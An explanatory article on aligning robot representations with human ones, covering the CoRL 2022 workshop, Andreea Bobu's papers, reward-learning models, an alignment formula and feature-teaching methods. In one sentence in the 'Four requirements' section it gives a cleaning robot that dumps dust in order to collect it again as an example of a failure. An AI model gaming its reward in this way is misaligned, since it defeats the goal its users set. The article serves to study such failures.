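# Aligning robot representations with humans: the CoRL 2022 workshop and Andreea Bobu's research agenda

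## What the workshop asked, and the background to the question

A robot's representation of a task is what it computes from its sensor readings and uses to decide what to do. Representation alignment is the problem of making that representation cover what the people around the robot care about. The problem became a research topic under its own name around 2022, when the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) hosted a workshop in Auckland called "Aligning Robot Representations with Humans". Much of the work comes from Andreea Bobu, who co-organised the workshop as a doctoral student at Berkeley and is now an assistant professor at MIT.

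Bobu's standard example is a robot arm carrying a cup. In a talk at the University of Maryland in February 2023, *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, she recounted how her lab's assistive robot had moved a cup to within inches of her face. The movement met the robot's criteria because it was "technically collision-free behavior". The robot's representation of the scene included whether a path would hit something, but not personal space.

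Adding personal space to the list wouldn't be enough, as Bobu's dissertation, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), explains. Almost any designer will think of efficient movement and keeping the cup upright. But a user may also care how near the arm comes or whether it carries a full mug around an expensive laptop, and what counts as "near" differs between people and situations. Bobu thinks listing everything in advance is very hard and perhaps impossible.

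Bobu applies the same diagnosis to a self-driving car that fatally hit jaywalking pedestrians, and to a flight control system that worked against its pilots until the aircraft dived into the ocean. The aircraft case fits less well than the cup example because, by her account, the system did not account for the pilot being unaware of a new design feature. That is more a gap in the system's model of what the pilot knew than a missing aspect of the task. Her own evidence comes mainly from assistive and personal robots.

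### Representations, features and rewards

Robots and people both perceive only part of the state of the world, robots through joint angles, camera images and estimated object positions, and people through their eyes and ears. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which formulates the problem mathematically, starts from a claim in cognitive psychology that people select what matters for a task from what they perceive and build a simplified description from it. For example, someone judging whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape might look around both, form a rough three-dimensional model of each and compare the models, ignoring colour.

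A robot's representation can be a similar reduction. The easiest kind to understand is a set of features, each a measurable aspect of the task, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop. For each feature, the robot has a function that turns its observations into a number.

A reward function scores situations by how well they serve what the person wants. Given a set of features, it can be as simple as a weighted sum that adds a fixed number of points for each centimetre of distance from the laptop and subtracts a fixed number for each degree of tilt. People rarely know their own weights, so the robot has to infer them from what people do. Roboticists have two main ways of doing this.

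In imitation learning, the robot copies the person's actions without inferring the reward behind them. This requires no model of human behaviour, but the robot also copies the person's mistakes and performs poorly when conditions change. In reward learning, the robot infers the reward function from demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or other input, then plans actions that score well on it. Because it has an estimate of why the person acted that way, it can do better in unfamiliar situations. But it needs a model of how human behaviour relates to reward, and often a lot of data.

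Both approaches assume that the person and the robot represent the task in the same way. Bobu and colleagues base their case on the problem that the person acts on her own representation, while the robot interprets her action using a different one. If her representation includes the laptop and the robot's doesn't, imitation can produce the wrong action and reward learning can produce the wrong reward, however carefully she demonstrates the task.

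### Inferring a reward from a noisy choice

How this goes wrong is easiest to see in the standard model of human choice. A robot could assume that people always pick the best option, but people slip and misjudge, and a single imperfect demonstration would then rule out the true reward for good. So roboticists usually assume that people are noisily rational: they tend towards better options and sometimes take worse ones. If a person chooses a trajectory ξ (a path of the robot through time) from a set of alternatives, the model gives that choice the probability

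$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

where r is the person's reward and the sum runs over all the alternatives. In words, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward).

The number β, which is zero or more, measures how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and a choice carries no information about what the person wants. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If the mug can take a short path over the laptop or a detour around it, and the person values the detour one unit more, she picks the detour 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Only the product of β and reward matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

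The robot learns from a person's choice by using the model and Bayes' rule to infer their reward function. It raises the probability of candidate reward functions that made the choice likely and lowers the probability of those that made it unlikely.

Now suppose that the robot has only one feature, path length, and gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person prefers the short path by one unit or that she prefers the long path by one unit. She takes the detour. With β fixed at 5, that choice had a probability of 0.7% under the first hypothesis and 99.3% under the second, so the robot becomes 99.3% confident that she prefers long paths. It will then take long paths everywhere, including in rooms with no laptop. The arithmetic is correct, but the robot has no feature for the laptop, so it could not attribute the detour to it.

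With β at 0.5, the same choice would have raised the robot's estimate only from 50% to 62%. Much of Bobu's work on noticing a mismatch uses this effect. The robot estimates its confidence that its representation can explain the person's behavior, and learns less when that confidence is low.

The model also gives too much probability to groups of similar options. If one path passes the laptop on the left, nine nearly identical paths pass it on the right, and all ten are equally good, the formula puts 90% of the probability on the right, though a person would probably see only two options. Bobu's dissertation presents an alternative called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which corrects for similarity between options. LESS still depends on representations, because paths are similar only in terms of some set of features.

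### Hand-written features and end-to-end learning

The robot has to get its representation from somewhere. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, distinguish two dominant approaches in robotics: building the structure in explicitly, and letting a learning system extract it implicitly. (Bobu and Peng are among the co-authors, so this is the same view of the field and not an independent one.)

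With hand-written features, an engineer decides what the robot can take into account, and the robot only has to learn how much each feature matters. This takes little data, and the result tends to carry over to new situations. But Sucholutsky and colleagues stress that such structure is "useful only if correct". A robot with the wrong features will misinterpret the guidance it gets, as the path-length robot did.

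With end-to-end learning, nobody has to list in advance what matters. A neural network maps raw observations, such as camera images, directly to actions or to a reward. The images in principle contain everything relevant, but Bobu and colleagues found in their review of more than 100 papers that good performance across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task, and few users will provide that many.

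The network may also pick up spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but are unrelated to what the person wants. If the laptop was at the left edge of the table in every demonstration, "keep right" fits the data as well as "keep away from the laptop". A robot that learns "keep right" will carry the mug over the laptop when the laptop is on the right.

One response is to make data easier to collect, by taking it from YouTube or virtual reality, or by reusing what a robot gathered earlier. Bobu and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee that such data represent the eventual user. This objection is stronger for some preferences than for others. Most people want their coffee kept upright, so a robot should be able to learn that from a large amount of data on other people's behaviour. It is less clear that the robot could learn from the same data how close is too close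 for one particular person.

In May 2022 Bobu and Andi Peng, then a doctoral student at MIT, proposed a way to combine the two approaches in a short paper, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. They suggested teaching the robot the representation first and the task second. The person first gives input only about what matters, for example what it means to be near the laptop. She then demonstrates or corrects the task itself, and the robot learns a reward based on the features it already has. The robot keeps the learning power of neural networks, and the person, instead of an engineer, decides what the features are. Bobu has called this a divide and conquer approach, in contrast to methods that learn the representation and the task together from the same data.

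Bobu and colleagues justify the extra stage mostly by arguing that teaching a representation separately should reduce the total amount of human input, because a representation is smaller than the task it describes and several tasks can share it. That seems right for a household robot that will handle mugs near laptops for years, but for a one-off task the first stage may just add work. The plan also needs people to be able to convey what they care about, so Bobu and her co-authors designed inputs for that purpose, such as guided movements that show a single feature and questions about which robot motions look most alike.

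### The workshop in Auckland

The CoRL workshop ran for a full day on 15 December 2022. The main public record of it is the call for papers, which contains questions but no conclusions. Bobu sent the call, *CfP to CoRL2022 Workshop on Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), to robotics and machine learning mailing lists that September.

The organisers wanted to bring together experts from representation learning, human-robot interaction and cognitive science. They invited eight speakers: Jacob Andreas (MIT), Daniel S. Brown (University of Utah), Matthew Gombolay (Georgia Tech), Mark Ho (Princeton), George Konidaris (Brown University), Lerrel Pinto (New York University), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) and Amy Zhang (Facebook AI Research).

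In the call, the organisers first asked what kinds of representation people form to plan and reach their goals. They then asked what kinds a robot should have, with candidates including features, knowledge graphs (networks of things and relations, such as a mug "on top of" a table) and object-centric representations, which describe a scene object by object. They also asked whether a representation should generalise across many tasks or specialise in each one. The answer matters for the proposal of May 2022, because teaching a representation separately is hardly worth the effort if it serves only one task.

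Two of the questions concern where human effort should go. The first is whether researchers should try to eliminate human input as far as possible or help people give the right kinds of input. The second is whether the community should put its effort into building good simulators and collecting a lot of human data in them, or into better ways of teaching robots. Bobu argues in her dissertation for treating people as active participants rather than "static data sources". The call leaves both questions open, and neither has an answer that holds for every task. Data from many people can replace the user's own input when most people want the same thing, but someone has to ask the user when preferences differ.

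Another question was whether natural language is "the" interface for communicating with robots. A person can name a feature in a few words, while a demonstration only hints at it, but a word like "close" does not specify a distance. Bobu has since worked on combining language with other kinds of input. One of the three papers her group had accepted at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference is about learning rewards from language and physical corrections together, where a push on the robot's arm can supply what the sentence leaves out.

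The organisers also asked how a robot could be more transparent about what its representation contains and lacks. Otherwise, people have to guess what they still need to teach it. The remaining questions covered the strengths and limits of existing representation learning techniques, and the role of vision and language in two-way communication between people and robots.

At least one paper from the day suggests that the organisers read their theme broadly. In *A Sequential Group VAE for Robot Learning of Haptic Representations* (Richardson, Kuchenbecker and Martius, 2022), a robot explored objects by touch. The model, a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers, used the fact that an object stays the same from one touch to the next to separate its lasting properties, such as size and mass, from things that vary between trials, such as its starting position. After very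 few observations, the compressed description accurately captured many of the object's properties. People care about size and mass too, but the model learned them without a human teacher, which puts the paper nearer to the "eliminate human input" end of the organisers' question.

### Documents with nearly the same title

Several documents share the workshop's title or come close to it:

- *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, May 2022. This is the short paper by Bobu and Peng that proposes teaching the representation before the task. They presented it at a workshop on collaborative robots at ICRA, a large robotics conference.
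- The same title, late 2022. Bobu, Peng and colleagues presented a poster at the Machine Learning Safety workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their co-authors were Pulkit Agrawal, Julie Shah and Anca Dragan. Sadigh (2022) gave a talk at the same workshop, also called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*.
- The same title, summer 2023. This is Bobu's Berkeley dissertation, with Dragan as adviser. It covers the formal problem, methods for teaching features, methods for detecting a mismatch, and the LESS model.
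- *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, by the five authors of the poster. They posted it online in February 2023 and published it in March 2024 at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. Bobu's CV lists it as *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, which is also the title of her Maryland talk and of a chapter in the dissertation.

The poster looks like an early version of the HRI paper, and the dissertation chapter covers the same material, so the three present one argument and don't independently support it.

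## What it means for two representations to be aligned

In the HRI paper, Bobu and colleagues argue for alignment as a research goal in five steps:

1. People judge a robot's behaviour through their own representation of the task.
2. The robot interprets what people show or tell it through its own representation.
3. If the two representations differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward or copy the wrong behaviour.
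4. The two will not match by default.
5. So researchers should work on alignment explicitly, in addition to teaching the task.

The second step hardly needs evidence, since a learning algorithm can only use what it computes. The others could be false.

### Do people simplify, and does a mismatch matter?

There is good evidence that people simplify when they plan. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested value-guided construal, the theory that people include a detail in their mental picture only if it improves the plan enough to be worth the effort. The theory's pre-registered predictions helped explain which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could recall. Judging a robot's route is different from planning one's own, but people probably simplify in both cases.

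People can also leave out things that matter to them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who gained 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty, but made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. Drivers with a strong bias to ignore ice drove straight over it and risked a crash, although they valued avoiding crashes as much as the others did. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of reward-learning methods, assumes unlimited attention, and the researchers found that it is not guaranteed to recover such behaviour. It might infer from the route that the driver doesn't much mind hitting cars.

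This supports the claim that a mismatch can produce the wrong reward. It also raises a problem for the goal of alignment, because a robot that matched this driver's representation perfectly would ignore ice too. Bobu and colleagues distinguish a person's true preferences from the reward she computes using her representation, and they discuss robots that know more than their users and could teach them. But their formula measures how well the robot's representation matches the person's, even if hers is missing something.

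Mismatches vary in how much harm they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in a robot's model of the human can cause large errors in the reward the robot infers. It also identifies assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. These results apply to errors in human models generally, and a wrong representation is only one source of such errors.

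Some differences between representations are harmless. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but produce the same list. A robot can likewise store a task in an unfamiliar form and still learn the right reward, as long as that form keeps all the information the person uses.

### Would representations converge anyway?

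The main challenge to the claim that representations won't match by default comes from research on large general-purpose models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. For each of a set of captioned images, they found the image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. They argue that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have fewer possible representations. If the same pressures shape human representations, a capable robot might end up with similar ones without anyone teaching it.

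Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. Robotics has no standard way of representing the world comparable to those for images and text. Special-purpose systems might also do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality.

Critics have since weakened the evidence further:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs to see what scores would arise by chance, and found that larger models can score higher for that reason alone. After they corrected for this, convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, though models still agreed on which items were neighbours.
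- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small pool, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.
- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. On a standard similarity measure the untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, so much of the similarity comes from the architecture and not from learning about the world.

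Newer evidence supports the other side. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes the direction inside a language model that most promotes a given word and rotates it into a model that also processes images. Adding the rotated direction to one region of an image changes which object the second model reports there. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of words, also works for other words. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to the criterion used, since two models can place the same items near each other without matching the distances between them.

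All of this concerns agreement between models, but the argument about robots depends on agreement with people. *Aligned Machine* (2026) found only moderate agreement between models' embeddings and people's comparative judgements. In robotics, *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scenes and instructions that a model represents as similar also correspond to similar arm movements. Across 12 robot models, this measure had a correlation of 0.717 with task success. But it uses recorded robot motion as the standard, which may not reflect what a particular user wants, so a robot could score well and still carry the mug over the laptop.

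General-purpose models will probably supply many of the features robots need, but they are less likely to identify which of those features matter to a particular person. The claim that representations won't match by default is therefore strongest for personal preferences.

### Is it worth aligning representations explicitly?

When a robot's representation differs from a person's, more task data might correct the mismatch without a separate effort to align the two. The argument for aligning them directly is that it takes less data, and *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence for this. Its method uses preference rankings of videos to adjust a robot's visual representation, then builds a reward from that representation. In a simulated task where the user wants objects pushed together, it succeeded more often than a method that used the same 150 rankings to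 predict the reward directly. The user was also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people's answers.

Moving a model's representation closer to the human one may not always improve performance. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or very low alignment with humans learned well from a few examples and models in the middle did worse. That result doesn't come from robots.

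### Four requirements and a formula

Bobu and colleagues want a robot's representation to meet four criteria. First, it should capture everything relevant to the task. In their example of a failure, a cleaning robot's representation covers only the amount of dust collected, so the robot earns the most reward by dumping dust and sweeping it up again. Second, the representation should leave out what is irrelevant, because irrelevant features can lead to spurious correlations. Third, people should be able to teach it with little time and effort. Fourth, they should be able to understand it.

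They combine these in a score for how well a robot representation φ_R aligns with a human representation φ_H:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here s is a situation (strictly, a sequence of states), and o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of it. Each representation turns its observations into a list of numbers. The matrix F translates the robot's list into the person's by estimating each of her features as a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The formula sums the squared errors of this translation over all situations, using the F that makes the total smallest. A large total means the robot has failed to capture something relevant.

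The last term discourages irrelevant content by subtracting a fixed amount λ, which the designer chooses, for every number in the robot's list. Higher scores are better, and no score can be above zero.

The third requirement, low human effort, is the reason F is linear. If any translation were allowed, raw camera images would have no error, provided they contained the relevant information. But the person would have to label many examples for the robot to learn such a complicated translation. Bobu and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that linear maps are a good stand-in for simple ones.

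Linearity has another advantage when the person's reward is a weighted sum of her features, with weights w. If the translation is exact, then

$$r = w^\top \phi_H = w^\top F^\top \phi_R = (Fw)^\top \phi_R$$

so the reward is also a weighted sum of the robot's numbers, and the robot has only one weight to learn for each. The restriction can be too strict, though. A robot that stores the coordinates of the mug and the laptop has all it needs to work out the distance between them, but distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so the robot scores badly.

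Explainability has no term of its own because Bobu and colleagues think it takes almost no extra work. Once the robot has learned a translation, it can show the person situations labelled with its estimates of her features, and she can check those estimates. They add that the translation itself must be understandable, perhaps with the help of language or visualisations.

### A worked example

Suppose the person uses two features, closeness to the laptop (x) and tilt (t). Each is either 0 or 1, which gives the four situations (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). We can compare three robots with λ set to 0.1.

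| Robot | Numbers stored | Error over four situations | Score over four situations | Score over (0,0) and (1,1) only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| B | x + t, x − t | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | x, t, an irrelevant number | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Robot A gets closeness exactly right but has to estimate tilt from it. Its best estimate is half of x. The squared errors in tilt are 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5, and the penalty for storing one number adds another 0.1.

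Showing the person labelled examples would also help here. Robot A would label a level mug beside the laptop as half tilted, and a fully tilted mug far from the laptop as level. She would see at once that something was wrong with how the robot represents tilt. But the robot can only produce tilt labels if it already knows that tilt is one of her features, and in practice it may not know that.

Robot B loses no information, since half the sum of its two numbers is x and half their difference is t. If the person's reward is −10x − t, robot B can represent it exactly with weights of −5.5 and −4.5. But someone inspecting those weights would struggle to see that the person cares ten times as much about the laptop as about tilt. "Almost for free" therefore seems optimistic, because information that can be recovered isn't necessarily easy to read.

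Now suppose that the robots only ever encounter (0,0) and (1,1), so the mug is tilted exactly when it is near the laptop. Closeness then predicts tilt perfectly, so Robot A has no error and, because it also stores the fewest numbers, scores best. If it later meets all four situations and keeps the translation it learned from two, its error is 2, which is higher than if it had learned the translation from all four. The formula sums over all situations, but a real test can only use a sample, and correlations in the sample can hide a missing feature.

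The example also shows that counting dimensions is a crude measure. Robot C is penalized 0.1 for its third number regardless of what that number records. Random noise would do little harm in a large dataset, but the mug's position on the table could do a lot, as with the robot that learned to keep right. If the number records a hazard that the person has overlooked, like the ice, the robot is penalized for including useful information.

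The score also depends on the size of λ. In their appendix, Bobu and colleagues use λ = 0.0001 to apply the formula to earlier experiments. The penalty for a thousand extra numbers is then only 0.1, so the scores mostly reflect translation error.

The formula also doesn't measure how much each error matters to the person. A robot that stored only tilt would score −1.6, the same as robot A. For someone with the reward −10x − t, missing the laptop is far worse than missing the tilt. One could weight the errors by their effect on reward, but that requires knowing the reward, which the robot is trying to learn.

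### Using a formula nobody can solve

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe φ_H. In the appendix, Bobu and colleagues compute scores against a known set of "true" features, which a real user can't supply. A robot could ask her for labels, but she may not be able to put numbers on everything she takes into account. Tian and colleagues say they can't solve their version of the problem exactly for this reason, and use a limited set of rankings instead.

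Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their formula, but argue that researchers can still use it to compare how closely methods approximate a solution and see which requirements each method fails to meet. Researchers can also use it to find existing tools that apply to the problem. For example, the formula expresses "leave out the irrelevant" as a penalty on the representation's size, so methods for compressing representations, such as the information bottleneck, could replace its crude count of dimensions.

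This is a reasonable defence of a definition, but comparing methods through a fitted translation has its own risks. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this kind of comparison with 20 vision models. They used a linear transformation to fit each model to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three images was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, refitted all 20 and checked whether the source model predicted them best. Even with millions of judgements, it did so less than 80% of the time. This is far above the 5% expected by chance, but the best-fitting representation is still often not the one that produced the judgements.

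This may not matter much for a robot that only needs to learn the right reward, since any representation with the right content will do. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know which method comes closest to how people think.

### Several people and several tasks

The formula above covers one person and one task. For several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning the robot to the union of the people's representations, to each person's representation separately, or to the union first and then to each person's.

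The union is easy to apply when people care about different things. If a second user cares about closeness and noise, the robot stores closeness, tilt and noise. With λ at 0.1, it scores −0.3 for each user, compared with −0.2 for a robot made for that user alone. The difference is small here but grows with the number of people, and every added feature is another possible source of spurious correlations. Specialising afterwards would help.

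Aligned features don't settle disagreements about how to value them. Two users may share a feature for noise but have opposite preferences about it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* notes that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

When there are several tasks, the robot's observations cover everything it might sense in any of them, and the human representation covers everything that matters in any of them. A feature can be essential for pouring coffee but irrelevant for wiping the table, so a shared representation that is minimal for the set of tasks may still contain distractions for each one.

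### The wider meaning of alignment

Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use a broader concept. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. The systems could be a monkey and a human looking at the same pictures, or two neural networks. To measure alignment, researchers choose the data, the systems, what to measure in each, how to turn the measurements into comparable representations, and a function that scores how well the representations match.

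Researchers may want to measure alignment, bring two representations into a shared space, or increase their agreement. The robotics formula involves all three, since ψ measures alignment, F brings the representations into a shared space, and the robot's task is to find the φ_R that increases ψ.

The main difference is symmetry. For simply describing how similar two systems are, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* recommends symmetric measures, which give the same result whichever system comes first. The robotics score measures only whether the person's features can be recovered from the robot's. Robot C passes that test, even though its third number can't be recovered from her features. A one-way score suits a robot that may need to know more than its user, although the penalty on dimensions discourages extra ones.

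Tian and colleagues instead define alignment for robots by similarity. Two representations align if, for any three videos, they agree on which of two is closer to the third. Robot B would also score perfectly on this measure, because taking the sum and difference rotates and stretches the space without changing which points are closer. A robot that stored 10x and t would not score perfectly, because it would treat a change in closeness as ten times as large as a change in tilt when the person sees them as equal. The factor of ten does not lower the linear score, because a linear translation can undo it. Similarity judgements can therefore reveal how much weight a person gives to each feature, which the linear score does not measure.

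## Four kinds of robot representation, and what happens when people teach them

In their review, Bobu and colleagues sort robots' learned representations into four kinds: identity, feature sets, embeddings and graphs. They conclude that more structure makes better alignment possible but always requires more human effort. The kinds differ in who makes that effort and what goes wrong when there is too little.

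### Identity: raw observations and a lot of data

A robot with an identity representation uses its raw observations directly, as in end-to-end learning. This discards nothing, but people have to put their effort into collecting data varied enough to keep the robot from learning spurious correlations.

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. This works only if the training tasks resemble the later ones, so Bobu and colleagues object that designers end up hand-picking tasks instead of hand-writing features.

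Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, including Bobu, took the large-data approach much further in *ROBOMETER* (2026). Robometer is a reward model that takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame. The team built it on a general vision-language model and trained it on more than a million trajectories, covering 21 types of robot as well as videos of people.

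Successful demonstrations are easy to label, because one can assume that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no such obvious labels, and earlier general-purpose reward models made little use of them. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained Robometer to judge which of two videos better completes the task. They constructed these pairs without asking anyone to rank them:

- A success beats a failure at the same task, and more progress beats less.
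- A video of the instructed task beats a video of a different task.
- A video beats a copy of itself in which part of the action runs backwards.

Robometer's rewards had, on average, a 14% higher rank correlation than the best earlier models' rewards, and Robometer was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. The tests included six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. Robots trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative for each application.

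These results weaken the objection that nobody can collect enough data, at least for judging whether a robot has done its task. They are less relevant to learning how a particular person wants it done, because none of the three kinds of pair compares two complete successes at the same task. Unless the instruction mentions the laptop, the model has no basis for rating a mug's path around it higher than a path over it.

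### Feature sets: teaching one feature at a time

A robot with the right set of features needs little data to learn, and people can understand what it has learned. If a feature is missing, as with the robot whose only feature was path length, the robot needs a way to acquire it.

A user could add a missing feature by labelling situations with numbers, but she would need to label a great many, and people are bad at giving precise values. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced feature traces as an easier input. To teach distance from the laptop, the process goes as follows:

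1. The person corrects the robot, and a confidence test indicates that its existing features can't explain the correction.
2. She places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions.
3. The robot turns each movement into comparisons, in which every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one.
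4. It adds comparisons in which the starting points of all traces have equal values, and so do the end points.
5. It trains a small neural network to agree with the comparisons.
6. It adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original correction and uses it to adjust the weight.

The network φ takes a state s and outputs a feature value. During training, the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

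$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the same noisily rational model, applied to feature values instead of rewards, so a trace that briefly moves the wrong way does not ruin the result. The target is 1 when an earlier state is compared with a later one, and 0.5 when two starting points or two end points are compared.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 7,410. The ten starting points form 45 more pairs and the ten end points another 45, making 7,500 in total. Because these 90 equality pairs are so outnumbered, Bobu and colleagues duplicated them and gave them ten times the weight.

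The total overstates how much the person has taught, because all 7,500 comparisons come from ten movements and neighbouring states are nearly the same. (An extended version of the study gives the average as 31 states, which would make the total 4,740.)

### How well feature traces worked

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a real arm with seven joints. They checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Most features closely resembled the true ones after ten traces. The robot learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

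The state in these tests consisted of 27 numbers giving the coordinates of the joints and objects. The researchers had wanted to include nine more for the orientation of the hand, but training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult". The network picked up spurious correlations between them, which most harmed the personal-space feature and the laptop feature when the laptop was in a new position. The main results therefore use only positions, except for the feature for keeping the cup upright, which uses only orientations.

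In the main experiments, the researchers chose which group of numbers the robot would use, which told it something about what mattered. Feature traces should make that kind of specification unnecessary. The researchers also tried letting the robot choose. It trained briefly on each group, using half the traces, and kept the group that better predicted the other half. The robot picked the right group about 85% of the time, and the feature it learned was worse when it picked the wrong one.

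In the reward tests, the robot started with two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the laptop, height above the table or personal space, depending on the task. One of the starting features, keeping the cup upright, had no effect on the true reward, so the robot also had to learn to ignore it. The comparison method learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations, with the same starting features and more data, an average of 61 states per demonstration. Learning from feature traces still produced a reward closer to the true one in all three tasks, whatever the number of traces or demonstrations. Its results also improved steadily with more data, while those of the comparison method did not.

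Twelve people then taught the same three features, using a simulator because of the pandemic. Most were young men, and all had a technical background. They gave ten traces per feature by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's was not statistically significant, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people. Rewards built on the users' features beat the demonstration method, even though that method used expert demonstrations from the physical arm.

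The researchers described to participants the feature they were to teach, but a user at home would have to identify it herself. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

In a longer study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) removed the known features, so people had to teach everything from scratch. With one simple feature, demonstrations eventually worked about as well as traces. When an expert taught two or three features, traces worked better. But when the 12 simulator users taught the features, that advantage was no longer reliable, because errors in several features added up.

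Bobu and colleagues advise taking that result "with a grain of salt", since it compares novices using a mouse with an expert using a real robot arm. That is fair, but the case for non-expert teaching then rests on robots that lack only one feature.

### Embeddings: asking what looks alike

An embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network learns all at once. The designer chooses its length, but no single number has to mean anything to a person.

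Unsupervised methods learn embeddings without human labels by training on a substitute task, such as reconstructing an image from its compressed version or predicting what the robot will observe next. They need no work from the user, but the designer has to find a task that requires the network to learn what matters. Reconstruction, for instance, rewards the network for storing whatever takes up a large part of the image, even if no one cares about it. Supervised methods use human input to shape the embedding, which ties it more closely to what people care about but takes more of their time.

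Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used similarity queries in *SIRL*, in which a person watches three robot trajectories and picks the two most alike. Two trajectories may follow very different paths and still seem alike because both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. Unlike feature traces, similarity queries don't require the person to break what she cares about into separate features.

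The answers should also be useful for more than one preference. Someone may want the robot to carry a favourite mug low, in case it falls, but on another day want it carried high to stay well clear of a crowded table. Height matters in both cases, even though the preference about it has reversed.

The network learns from the answers through a triplet loss. For an anchor trajectory A, a similar one P and a dissimilar one N, the loss is

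$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a safety margin. The loss is zero once N is further from A than P is, by at least the margin. Since neither of the two similar trajectories is naturally the anchor, the method computes the loss with each of them in that role and adds the results.

Suppose the embedding is a single number, the two similar trajectories are at 0 and 2, the odd one out is at 3, and α is 1. With the trajectory at 0 as anchor, the loss is max(4 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0. With the trajectory at 2 as anchor, the loss is max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) = 4, because the anchor is closer to the odd one out than to the similar trajectory. Training changes the network to reduce the total loss, for example by moving the odd one out to 5, where both losses are zero.

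### Similarity queries in simulation and with people

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, a small grid where each trajectory consists of 19 numbers and a robot arm where each consists of 2,037. A simulated person answered between 100 and 1,000 queries based on four true features. The researchers then measured how well a linear model could recover those features from the embedding, much as the alignment formula does, and how well the robot could use the embedding to learn 20 new preferences.

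With 1,000 queries, similarity beat all the alternatives on both measures in both environments. With 100 queries, it did not help with learning preferences on the arm. An embedding trained on similarity alone did no better than chance, and one that started from unsupervised training did only as well as unsupervised training by itself.

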